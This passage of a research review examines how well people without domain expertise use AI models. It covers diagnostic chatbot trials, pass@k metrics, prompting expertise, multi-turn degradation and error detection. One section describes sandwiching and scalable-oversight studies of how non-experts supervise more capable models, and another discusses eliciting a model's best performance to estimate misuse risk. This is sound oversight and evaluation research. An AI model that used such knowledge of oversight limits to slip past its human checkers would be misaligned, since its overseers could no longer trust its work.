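The best evidence that a chatbot's questions help comes from a Google study of people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four questioned the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and one of these showed provisional lists first.

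The researchers checked the lists against diagnoses that participants later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead. The versions that followed a doctor's standard questions included the reported diagnosis in their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own questions. That difference could easily be due to chance. Getting the model to ask enough questions seems to matter more than giving it a script.

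The model could also make good use of an incomplete description. Doctors who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists of possible diagnoses than the model did, and the gap was larger when they felt unsure of the diagnosis. They might have done better if they had asked the questions themselves.

Only about 9% of the participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have misremembered it or known it before they started. More importantly for the interaction gap, Breda and colleagues scored the model's list, not what the user concluded from it. The study therefore shows that questions can bring out missing information, but not whether people then recognise the right answer.

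In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with both an ordinary model and one that asked for more details, without knowing which was which. Participants rated the questioning model as more helpful and better suited to their situation, which suggests that they didn't lose patience with its questions. The study didn't measure whether its answers were more accurate.

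### What would close the gap?

The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how much each change could achieve. Suppose the models had asked such good questions that a relevant condition came up in 94.9% of conversations, as often as when they had the full scenario. If users still kept it only half the time, the share of correct final answers would be:

94.9% × (34.5 / 68.6) ≈ 48%

That is about the same as the control group achieved without a chatbot. If users had had the same conversations but always kept a relevant suggestion, about 69% would have been right. Helping people choose would therefore have improved results more than perfect questioning. The estimate slightly understates the benefit of questioning, because a model with more information should also make fewer wrong suggestions, which would make the choice easier.

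A model could make choosing easier by offering fewer conditions, ranking them and explaining how to tell them apart, but longer explanations may not help. *AI Knows Best? (2025)* had 95 people judge whether tutors had praised students appropriately, with advice from GPT-4. They did better than people without AI but worse than GPT-4 alone. Neither of two explanation styles significantly improved their accuracy, and reading them took extra time.

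Developers can also give users a written summary. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation (2026)* tested chatbots that write a sheet of notes during the conversation, including questions to ask the doctor. All three groups had the sheet, so the trial can't show how much the sheet helps compared with a chat alone.

Another option is to have a doctor make the final choice instead of the patient, but this still depends on expertise. In Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, a Google chatbot interviewed 100 patients at a Boston clinic before their appointments, and their doctors received the conversation and the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses. The list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and had it in the top three in 75%. The study had no comparison group,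 and the doctors could see the list before making their own diagnosis, which may have raised these figures.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed difficult cases. Those with a model were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a model diagnosed it correctly and none of the others did. The students' partial medical training may have helped them use the model well, but the cases were also much harder than those in the Oxford trial, so there was more for a model to add.

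Even fully trained doctors can get less from a model than it achieves alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. These doctors knew which symptoms mattered, so they probably had trouble using the model or trusting its answers. In *AI Knows Best?*, experienced tutors often overruled GPT-4 when it was right, while people with no tutoring experience followed it more consistently. When a model is usually right, expertise can widen the gap between what the model achieves alone and what people achieve with it.

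Training the general public to use models seems largely untested in medicine. A general lesson may not be enough, since many participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial never sent the models a photograph, even after training. A more specific lesson could teach people to describe when a symptom started and how it has changed, and then ask the model which of its suggestions fits best and why. The Oxford scenarios and conversations are public, so researchers could test such a lesson on the same cases.

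## How much does success depend on repeated attempts and careful prompting?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. The answer also depends on how the person asks. When a developer says that a model "can" do a task, this may mean that the model usually succeeds for an ordinary user, or that it succeeded once in a hundred tries for a specialist who had spent weeks on the instructions.

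### One attempt, any attempt, every attempt

Besides pass@1 (one attempt succeeds) and pass@k (at least one of k attempts does), researchers use pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

The usual way to calculate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. Running a model exactly k times on each problem gives a noisy figure, so they ran it n times, where n is larger than k, and counted the successes, c. The estimate for one problem is:

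pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Researchers then average the result over all problems.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Treating the observed 30% as the true success rate instead gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Chen and colleagues show that this second method underestimates pass@5 on average.

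Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time. Their benchmark puts customer-service agents in conversation with simulated customers. The estimate is similar:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%.

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in one attempt, but its pass^8, the average chance of completing a task eight times in a row, was only about 25%. If every task had had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The actual figure was much higher, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. The scores are dated, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still considers τ-bench well suited to testing reliability, partly because it can show how errors build up over a conversation.

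### Who benefits from retries?

Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 30%. Model A has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while Model B always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the others. If each model gets ten attempts at a randomly chosen task, Model A's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, while Model B's is still 30%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
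| pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| pass@10 | 97% | 30% |
| pass^10 | under 0.001% | 30% |
| User picks one of ten answers at random | 30% | 30% |

The last row is for a user who can't tell which attempt is right. Model A nearly always gives this user at least one right answer in ten attempts, but they still end up with a right answer only 30% of the time. Retrying doesn't help this user with either model.

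Most people can tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. Suppose a novice using Model A accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and keeps asking until an answer looks right. The answer they accept will be right about 46% of the time:

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46

If a model's answers are right 30% of the time, an expert and a novice who must each use its first answer will both score 30%. With up to ten attempts, an expert who accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would end up with a right answer about 87% of the time. So retries can increase the advantage of expertise even if the expert and the novice write identical prompts.

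Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, on a set of programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when unit tests (small programs that check whether the code works) were used to pick a successful attempt, but only 44.5% when the researchers picked the attempt in which the model had the most confidence. Most of the benefit of 100 attempts therefore depended on having the tests.

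A novice can sometimes check a short answer by asking the model the same question ten times and taking the most common reply. This works when the right answer keeps coming up and the wrong ones vary, but not when the model keeps making the same mistake.

The model's settings can also favour one measure over another. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a more varied set of attempts is more likely to include a success. Choosing the temperature that gives the best pass@100 may therefore make the model worse for someone who asks once.

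### How expertise gets into a prompt

If the paint on a bedroom ceiling is peeling, a novice might ask a model which paint sticks best. A builder would state the problem correctly by asking where the damp is coming from. The builder would also mention that the peeling gets worse after cold nights but not after rain, which the novice may not think relevant. They might suggest a method, such as ruling out condensation before looking for a leak. If the model proposed sealing the room's air vents, the builder would reject the suggestion because it would trap more moisture.

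All of this is domain expertise, even though the user supplies it in the prompt. Prompting skill would be knowing, for example, that a model may do better if the user gives it examples or asks it to check its work.

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025) compared 50 professional artists with a matched group of laypeople using the same image generator. The artists copied a given picture more accurately and came up with more varied ideas of their own. Knowing how to describe a picture probably helped, but the artists may also have been better at seeing what was wrong with each draft.

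### What beginners leave out

The most detailed evidence about novices' prompts comes from programming students in early 2023, so it involves very old models. Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 students who had taken one programming course for *StudentEval*. For each problem, a student saw a few examples of what a program should produce and described the program in English. Codex then wrote the program, and the student saw which tests it failed and could try again. All 48 problems were easy enough for Codex to solve from an expert's description.

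The students' first descriptions worked 29% of the time (187 of 637). After retries, they had solved about 58% of the problems. They could tell whether an attempt had worked because the researchers gave them tests, which people who ask a model for a contract or a diet plan don't usually have.

Babe and colleagues then ran each student's prompt 200 times on each of five other models to see how much luck had affected the students' results. With GPT-3.5, students' first prompts succeeded 45% of the time on average if they had originally worked and 11% of the time if they had originally failed. A few prompts that had failed for students worked more than 80% of the time on one of these models. With the smaller models, nearly 10% of the prompts that had worked for students succeeded less than 20% of the time. One attempt can therefore mislead a student about whether a prompt is good.

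Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, used the same prompts to test whether students' prompts failed because they used the wrong technical words or because they left out information. Replacing informal terms with standard ones produced no reliable improvement. Information mattered much more. A student's final prompt succeeded 86% of the time when it contained every fact on a list drawn up by experienced teachers, and 40% of the time when at least one fact was missing.

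The teachers had compiled each list partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, which probably exaggerates the difference. But the students' retries also suggest that including the necessary facts matters. Some students got stuck in cycles where one prompt after another produced the same wrong results. In 90% of these cycles, the prompts lacked a necessary fact, but three-quarters of the edits only reworded what was already there. Students who got into a cycle eventually solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for those who didn't.

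One problem asked for a program that calculates a shopping bill. The detail most often missing from students' prompts was that the total should have two decimal places. Most students added it after a failed test showed them an unrounded number. Retrying worked well here because students could see from the failure what was missing.

### One-sentence hints

The strongest models of autumn 2026 have far more knowledge than Codex did, but they don't always apply it. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested this in *LabBench* for Gamow Labs, a company that sells data for training and testing AI in biology. They built 20 tasks from real laboratory records. In each task, an agent received everything the laboratory knew at a certain point and had to decide what to do next. They graded the agent on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best,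 each meeting about 41% of the criteria.

They then selected five central decisions that all five tested agents had got wrong. They added one sentence to each task, directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without giving it the answer. It then got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from 33% to 64%.

In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. After the sentence "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander" was added to the prompt, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

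The researchers ran each task only once with the hint and once without it, so GPT-6 Astra might have got some of these decisions right on a second try without the hint. Luck is unlikely to explain all five, because even with a 50% chance on each decision, the model would get all five right only 3% of the time. However, nobody tested whether an uninformative extra sentence, such as "check your answer carefully", would also have helped.

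A bigger limitation is that whoever wrote the hints already knew what the laboratory had decided and where the agents had gone wrong. An expert facing a new problem would know neither. So the experiment shows that one sentence can be enough, but not how often an expert would think of the right one. To measure that, researchers could ask experts and novices who haven't seen the answers to each add one sentence to the prompt, then run every version many times.

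Some hints may not need an expert. The advice about causes and bystanders applies to many experiments, so a developer could include it in the model's standard instructions. But another hint explained how to judge a particular kind of laboratory measurement, which a novice probably wouldn't know how to do. In that task, the agent corrected its central decision, but its score rose only from 35% to 40%.

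Elicitation is the search for a model's best performance, using methods such as better prompts, tools, retries and extra training. Without the hints, a tester would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra couldn't make these five decisions.

### Facts that arrive one at a time

People often give a model the facts over several messages, especially if they don't know at first which ones matter. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects performance by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals in later messages how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

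Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the same pieces were in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their performance with the whole instruction, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem.

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times in each format. Spreading out the facts lowered the models' scores in their best runs by only 16% but more than doubled the gap between their best and worst runs. A tester who reported only the best of several runs would therefore miss most of the loss that an ordinary user, who has the conversation once, would experience.

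The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing facts and then build on their guesses. An expert may notice a wrong guess and start again. With GPT-4o, a final message repeating all the facts raised the average score on four kinds of task from 59% to 77%. The average was 91% when the model received the same facts in a single message at the start. A user whose conversation has gone wrong would therefore do better to open a new one and put everything in the first message, if they know by then what the model needs. The simulated user always had every necessary fact and usually revealed them all, so a real novice could do worse.

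Newer models still do worse when a task is spread over several messages. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4, on adapted versions of 414 of these tasks. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with a single message to 55.4% over several. In coding, though, those three models dropped much less, from 96–98% with one message to 88–95% over several.

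On database tasks, the same three models scored 43% or less over several messages. That result looks a little suspicious, because five of the eight models scored between 42% and 43% despite differing greatly in ability. Something about the tasks or the scoring may have limited their scores, so the overall loss could be smaller than it appears.

The experiment also shows that a proposal can lower accuracy even after the user withdraws it. When the simulated user proposed a change and then withdrew it, accuracy on the same task was 8 points lower than in conversations without the proposal. It fell by about the same amount when the proposal and its rejection were in a single message. Someone who spots a mistake in a draft may therefore do better to start again without mentioning it than to tell the model to ignore it.

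*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five small models to answer a request spread over several messages as they would if it came in one, which largely closed the performance gap. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that larger models will not solve the problem, and instead adds a second model that turns what the user has said into explicit instructions. This second model may work well when the user's wording is vague, but neither method can supply a fact that only the user knows and never mentions.

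### Separating the prompt from the model

Researchers can measure how much of a result comes from the prompt with a crossed design. They collect prompts for the same tasks from novices and experts, then run every prompt many times on several models. Here are some invented success rates:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' prompts | 20% | 55% |
| Experts' prompts | 60% | 75% |

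Experts' prompts score 40 points higher than novices' with the older model and 20 points higher with the newer one, so the newer model halves the disadvantage of novice prompting. A developer who tested only experts' prompts would have measured a 15-point improvement and missed the 35-point improvement for novices.

Running each prompt many times reduces the effect of luck, but researchers also need enough people to write the prompts. Suppose 20 novices write one prompt each, and the prompts' true success rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 25 points. If researchers run each prompt r times, the standard error of the average is:

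√(25² / 20 + (50² − 25²) / (20 × r))

With prompts from 20 novices, running each prompt ten times gives a standard error of 6.4 points. Running each prompt 200 times reduces it only to 5.6, because 20 people are still a small sample. Recruiting 40 novices and running each prompt ten times would reduce it to 4.5 points with far fewer runs.

StudentEval comes close to this design, but it uses only expert descriptions that were known to work with Codex. The experts' success rate with that model was therefore guaranteed to be 100%, so the study can't show how often an expert's first prompt would fail.

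Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, ran a crossed experiment that compared users of two models rather than novices and experts. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator, making at least ten attempts. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which model they had. Those with DALL-E 3 made closer copies and wrote prompts that were 24% longer.

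The researchers then ran each group's prompts on both models. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced about half of the total improvement. The other half came from the different prompts people wrote when they had DALL-E 3. Those prompts did not clearly improve results on DALL-E 2, apparently because it couldn't use the extra detail.

The even split is less certain than it sounds. The researchers measured the model's contribution precisely, but their figures imply a wide confidence interval for the prompts' contribution, from about a tenth to nearly two-thirds of the improvement.

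Another group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 automatically rewriting their prompts. This rewriting removed 58% of the newer model's advantage. GPT-4 had no access to the target picture, and it often added details the user didn't want or changed the prompt's meaning.

People adapt their prompts to a new model, so running their old prompts on it can underestimate how well they would do. Crossed designs also work best for tasks that take a single prompt. In a longer conversation, each message depends on the model's last answer, so researchers can't simply reuse the user's messages with another model. They need new participants or a simulated user.

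### Do newer models still reward careful prompting?

Careful prompting seems to matter less than it used to. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested common techniques, such as giving examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, on 218 programming tasks. The techniques helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its answers worse. But the newer of two small Qwen models still benefited a lot. The study appeared in August 2026, but all its models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

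*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that changing a prompt's format usually affects larger models less than smaller ones. The effect was also usually smaller for models trained to follow instructions than for models without that training. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review, reports that later models may not need carefully written examples, but their responses can still depend on how the user specifies the task, the output format and the available tools.

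Many tests of prompting can't show whether expertise matters, because the task already includes every necessary fact. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on questions from the American law school entrance exam. One prompt contained little more than the question, while another told the model to act as an instructor with a perfect score and work through the answers systematically. Both gave the same facts, so the comparison tests only the wording.

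Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models cope better with poor prompts, but one added sentence still changed all five of GPT-6 Astra's decisions in LabBench. These results suggest that general prompting tricks are losing value faster than the knowledge an expert puts into a prompt. The evidence is thin, since LabBench tested only five hints on one model. A crossed test of novices' and experts' prompts on the strongest 2026 models would answer the question much better, but nobody appears to have published one.

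### Which measure fits which claim?

To test whether people without domain expertise can use a model, researchers should have novices write their own prompts and measure whether they succeed in one attempt. An attempt is one normal session, including any follow-up questions the novice would usually ask. If researchers picked the best of ten sessions, they would overstate the model's usefulness, because a novice at home has nobody to pick the best one for them.

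If someone will rely on the model repeatedly, pass^k is also useful. A model that handles 95% of customer requests correctly has only a 36% chance of handling 20 in a row correctly (0.95²⁰).

To estimate the most harm a model could help someone do, testers should look for its best performance. An attacker can try many times and may need to succeed only once, and some attackers are experts. Testers should use skilled prompts, good tools and many attempts, and assume that the attacker can recognise a success. A low success rate on single attempts (pass@1) by novices would be poor evidence that a model is safe.

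Tests should allow a realistic number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14% with three attempts and 92% with 50. Fifty attempts may be easy when a computer can check each result in seconds, but not when each one takes weeks of laboratory work and uses up expensive materials.

Even a best-effort score may be too low, because the testers may have missed a useful hint that someone else finds after the model's release. A safety margin should allow for that, and it should be wider if the testers had only a few days.

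## Can a novice tell when the result is wrong?

People with little domain expertise often miss serious errors in work they produce with a model, and experts miss some of the same errors. Whether either group catches them depends largely on having something reliable to check the work against.

### Finished work and correct work

Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts each use a model to prepare a budget forecast. An accountant who took no part then checks every finished forecast for errors that would change a decision. These are invented results:

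| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand in a finished forecast | 80 | 80 |
| Say that they succeeded | 72 | 70 |
| Hand in a valid forecast | 40 | 64 |
| Hand in an invalid forecast | 40 | 16 |

Half of the novices' finished forecasts are invalid, compared with a fifth of the experts'. A study that only counted finished forecasts, or asked people how they had done, would show almost no difference between the groups.

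Researchers can't rely on novices to report whether they succeeded, because recognising a bad forecast takes much of the same knowledge as making a good one. Satisfaction surveys can measure whether users found a model quick and pleasant to use, but not whether the work is right.

Some people try to check an answer by asking the model how sure it is. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a board-game player who asked an assistant whether it was certain of a move and had considered other outcomes, but often paid less attention to the board. The player scored 41 discs with the assistant's help and 26 without it, when the median unaided score was 28.5. The questions did no harm because the assistant played well, but the player might not have noticed if it had played badly.

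### Four measures of error detection

- Share of planted errors caught: researchers put known errors into a piece of work and count how many a person finds.
- Share of correct outputs wrongly rejected: this is how often a person rejects something that was right. People in the Oxford medical trial did this when they passed over a chatbot's correct suggestions.
- Match between confidence and accuracy, or calibration: if people are right about 80% of the answers they call 80% certain, their confidence matches their accuracy.
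- Invalid work submitted as finished: this is the share of finished submissions that an expert grader finds invalid. In the forecasting example, it is 50% for novices and 20% for experts.

The share of errors a reviewer catches means little without the share of correct outputs they reject. Suppose a model produces 70 sound drafts and 30 faulty ones. A reviewer who decides by coin toss catches half of the faulty drafts but also rejects half of the sound ones, so 30% of the accepted drafts are still faulty. A reviewer who catches 24 of the faulty drafts and rejects 14 of the sound ones accepts 62 drafts, of which 6 (about 10%) are faulty.

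To measure wrongful rejection, researchers have to include work they know is correct. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) did this in a study that 56 students in Milan completed. Some of the answers the students evaluated were correct reference answers, which they believed an AI had written.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that people can spot errors. Someone who calls every answer 70% certain, and is right 70% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Researchers should also check whether people are less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

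People who know they are looking for planted errors are probably more alert than usual, so counting the invalid work that people submit of their own accord is closer to ordinary use.

### Twenty professionals and a missing column

In an October 2026 study, Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals a take-home assessment adapted from one that a large American software company had used to hire data scientists. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and they described their thinking aloud as they worked.

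The instructions warned that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute, which introduced the circularity described earlier. A program might define a likely leaver as someone who works late and attends few meetings, then "predict" leavers from those same two measures.

Fifteen people submitted a notebook with a trained model, and 11 of those models were circular without their makers noticing.

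The researchers also rated how much of the work each person left to the agent. People who delegated more produced more complete notebooks (a correlation of 0.59) but understood them less well (−0.73). Two designers submitted notebooks that scored 100% for completeness but scored zero on questions about how their models worked.

Four experts guided the agent closely and reviewed its output critically. Their notebooks averaged only 16% for completeness but 62% for validity, compared with 79% and 52% for the nine people who reviewed the output superficially. One expert delegated too much, handing everything to several agents and running out of time before reviewing the result.

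Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about completeness. People who understood their work well scored 62% for validity and the others scored 51%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The graders also skipped any validity question that didn't apply, so someone who never trained a model couldn't lose marks for training a circular one.

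People who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in the result afterwards (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied (0.53), but the researchers found no significant link between trust and the result's completeness or validity. With 20 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest link.

Participants then reviewed other work containing planted errors, without AI. About 70% noticed that an analysis wrongly left out people who hadn't adopted a tool. Nobody noticed that another passage explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the actual correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. Finding the second error required comparing the text with the number, and careful reading isn't enough if a person doesn't know what to compare. One designer who read much of the agent's output said, "I … cannot really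 pick out issues, but I will keep reading."

A sample of 20 can show that a problem exists and isn't rare. Eleven of the 15 models were circular, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 89% for the true rate among people like these doing this task. The sample is too small to show whether expertise protects against the problem. Seven of the nine novices' models were circular (78%), as were four of the six experts' (67%), and the margin of error on that 11-point gap is about 46 points either way.

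The researchers also didn't assign people to delegate more or less, so those who delegated more may have differed in other ways. All 20 participants worked at one company. They had 30 minutes for an assessment that originally gave applicants several days, and more time might have let the more careful experts finish. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

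### Sandwiching

AI safety researchers face a similar problem when they ask how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed studying this with a method called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than experts. The non-experts use the model to try to match the experts' results, without consulting the experts or using anything the experts have written. When the non-experts believe the results are good enough, the experts grade them.

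This design suits claims about novices because the novices must decide for themselves when to trust the model, and experts use their knowledge only to grade the work.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version of this test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions, many on specialised subjects, and questions about long stories they had only five minutes to consult.

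| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, people alone | 57% | 49% |
| Accuracy, model alone with the best prompting tested | 66% | 67% |
| Accuracy, people with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Accuracy, published estimates for experts | 90% | 94% |
| Average confidence, people alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence, people with the model | 80% | 75% |

People using the model did better than people or the model alone, but on the exam questions their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues measured calibration by sorting answers into five confidence levels and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level. The average gap rose from 6 to 12 points on the exam questions but fell from 17 to 7 on the story questions. One likely reason is that people could check the model's claims against the story, while on the exam questions they had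 only their own knowledge and the model. Even when the group's combined exam answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

The researchers gave participants an important advantage over real-life users by revealing the correct answer after each question, which let them learn when to trust the model. The researchers also used an answer key instead of expert graders and excluded the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because those two people did better alone than the model did.

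Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for some of the gains. People may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. If people who don't know an answer guess among the four options, a score of 57.2% means that they know about 43% of the answers:

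0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57

With simple prompting, the model also scored 57.2% on the exam questions. If people copied it whenever they didn't know the answer, and it was equally accurate on those questions, they would score:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

They actually scored 75.4%. So the whole improvement on the exam questions could have happened without anyone catching any of the model's errors. But the model may have been less accurate on the questions people didn't know, in which case people must have contributed something more.

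Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with a 2023 version of GPT-4, telling participants that it was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people answered specialised questions on which the model was 75% accurate. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

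A study of novices should report what they would have scored by accepting every answer from the model. If the model is right 90% of the time and novices using it also score 90%, their score is no evidence that they can tell which answers are wrong.

### Patent lawyers after three months

Novices might get better at spotting errors as they work with a model. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* summarises a 2026 experiment on how using AI affects lawyers' own judgement. The researchers studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months, then tested them without AI.

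*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, describes an experiment with 133 patent lawyers. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them a drafting assistant that Google was developing, while the other 43 worked without it. After about 10 days and again after about 90 days, the lawyers drafted parts of a patent for a fictional invention. Attorneys at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

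The AI assistant improved patent drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). Park reports that lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior ones.

At the end, everyone corrected an error-filled patent draft without using AI. Patent lawyers look out for words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent protects. Someone without legal training would probably miss them.

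Senior lawyers who had used the assistant scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on this task than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them scored high and more scored low. David Autor, the economist who led the study, calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

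The data don't support the second half of that phrase. Only 24 junior lawyers completed the correction task, and only seven were in the control group. The margin of error on the juniors' result is roughly plus or minus 0.9 standard deviations, so they could have gained as much as the seniors. By the same rough method, the seniors' gain of 0.45 has a margin of about 0.5, although statistical adjustments may have made the researchers' own estimate more precise.

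The preregistration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, allowed for up to 350 participants and planned for them to correct sample drafts in both rounds. Park lists the correction task only in the second round. Including it in the first would have helped show how much each lawyer improved. The graders also used a general quality scale, which doesn't separate missed errors from unnecessary changes to text that was already correct.

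Google paid for the study, supplied the assistant and employed six of the seven authors. Even the junior participants were practising patent lawyers, so the results provide little evidence about people with no legal training.

Other studies suggest that experience isn't the only thing that matters. Reyes ran a randomised experiment in which students wrote better essays unaided a week after having access to AI. The gains were larger among those who had used it to explain concepts than among those who had used it to generate text. Scientific American describes a study in which Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths without help after they began using an AI tool. The study compared results before and after the tool arrived, so other changes may have contributed.

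### When software can do the checking

A novice doesn't have to judge a result if a program can do it reliably. Cotra contrasts the board game Go, where a program can determine who won, with health advice, where no simple rule identifies a good answer. Programs can also check some useful work. If someone asks for a faster version of a program, a computer can time both versions and compare their outputs. A good check also makes retries worthwhile, because the novice can keep the attempt that passes.

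Proof checkers verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, so a novice can rely on a proof that they don't understand. But somebody still has to make sure that it proves the right thing. Suppose a novice asks for a proof that a sorting program works, and the model proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would also pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The statement to be proved should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

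Ordinary software tests have the same weakness, since they cover only what their author thought of. A novice can ask an AI system to write the tests, but it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. In Ma and colleagues' study, one novice had agents criticise each other's work and another asked the agent whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both notebooks were complete, but neither novice discovered that their model was circular.

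The researchers had a similar experience when they used a language model to help with grading. Human experts had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on questions about whether a model was valid, where the language model sometimes missed the circularity.

An expert could write a program that compares the columns used to define a leaver with the columns used to predict one. Thousands of novices could then use it without understanding the problem. This is probably the best case for replacing expert judgement with software, but it still depends on an expert who knew what to check. The program also wouldn't show that the invented definition of a leaver was any good. The company would need records of who actually left to test that.

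Novices may also struggle to say what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software development, where non-experts may be unable to specify their goal fully or verify the result. For example, a person who wants an online shop may not think to say that two customers shouldn't be able to buy the last item at the same time. The software could then pass every test they request and still let the shop sell goods it doesn't have.

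Researchers can test whether a check is good enough by giving it to novices and having experts grade the work that passes. If experts find serious faults in 1 of 200 passing results, novices can probably rely on the check for low-stakes work of that kind. If they find serious faults in 60, someone with domain expertise still has to review the results or improve the check.

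## Can usage records or simulated users replace trials with real novices?

Trials with novices are so slow that the models tested may be out of date by the end. Two substitutes could give quicker answers. One is to study the records AI companies already hold of people using their models for real work, which cover far more people than any trial could recruit. The other is to have one language model play a novice while another helps it. This costs little, and researchers can repeat it whenever a new model comes out.

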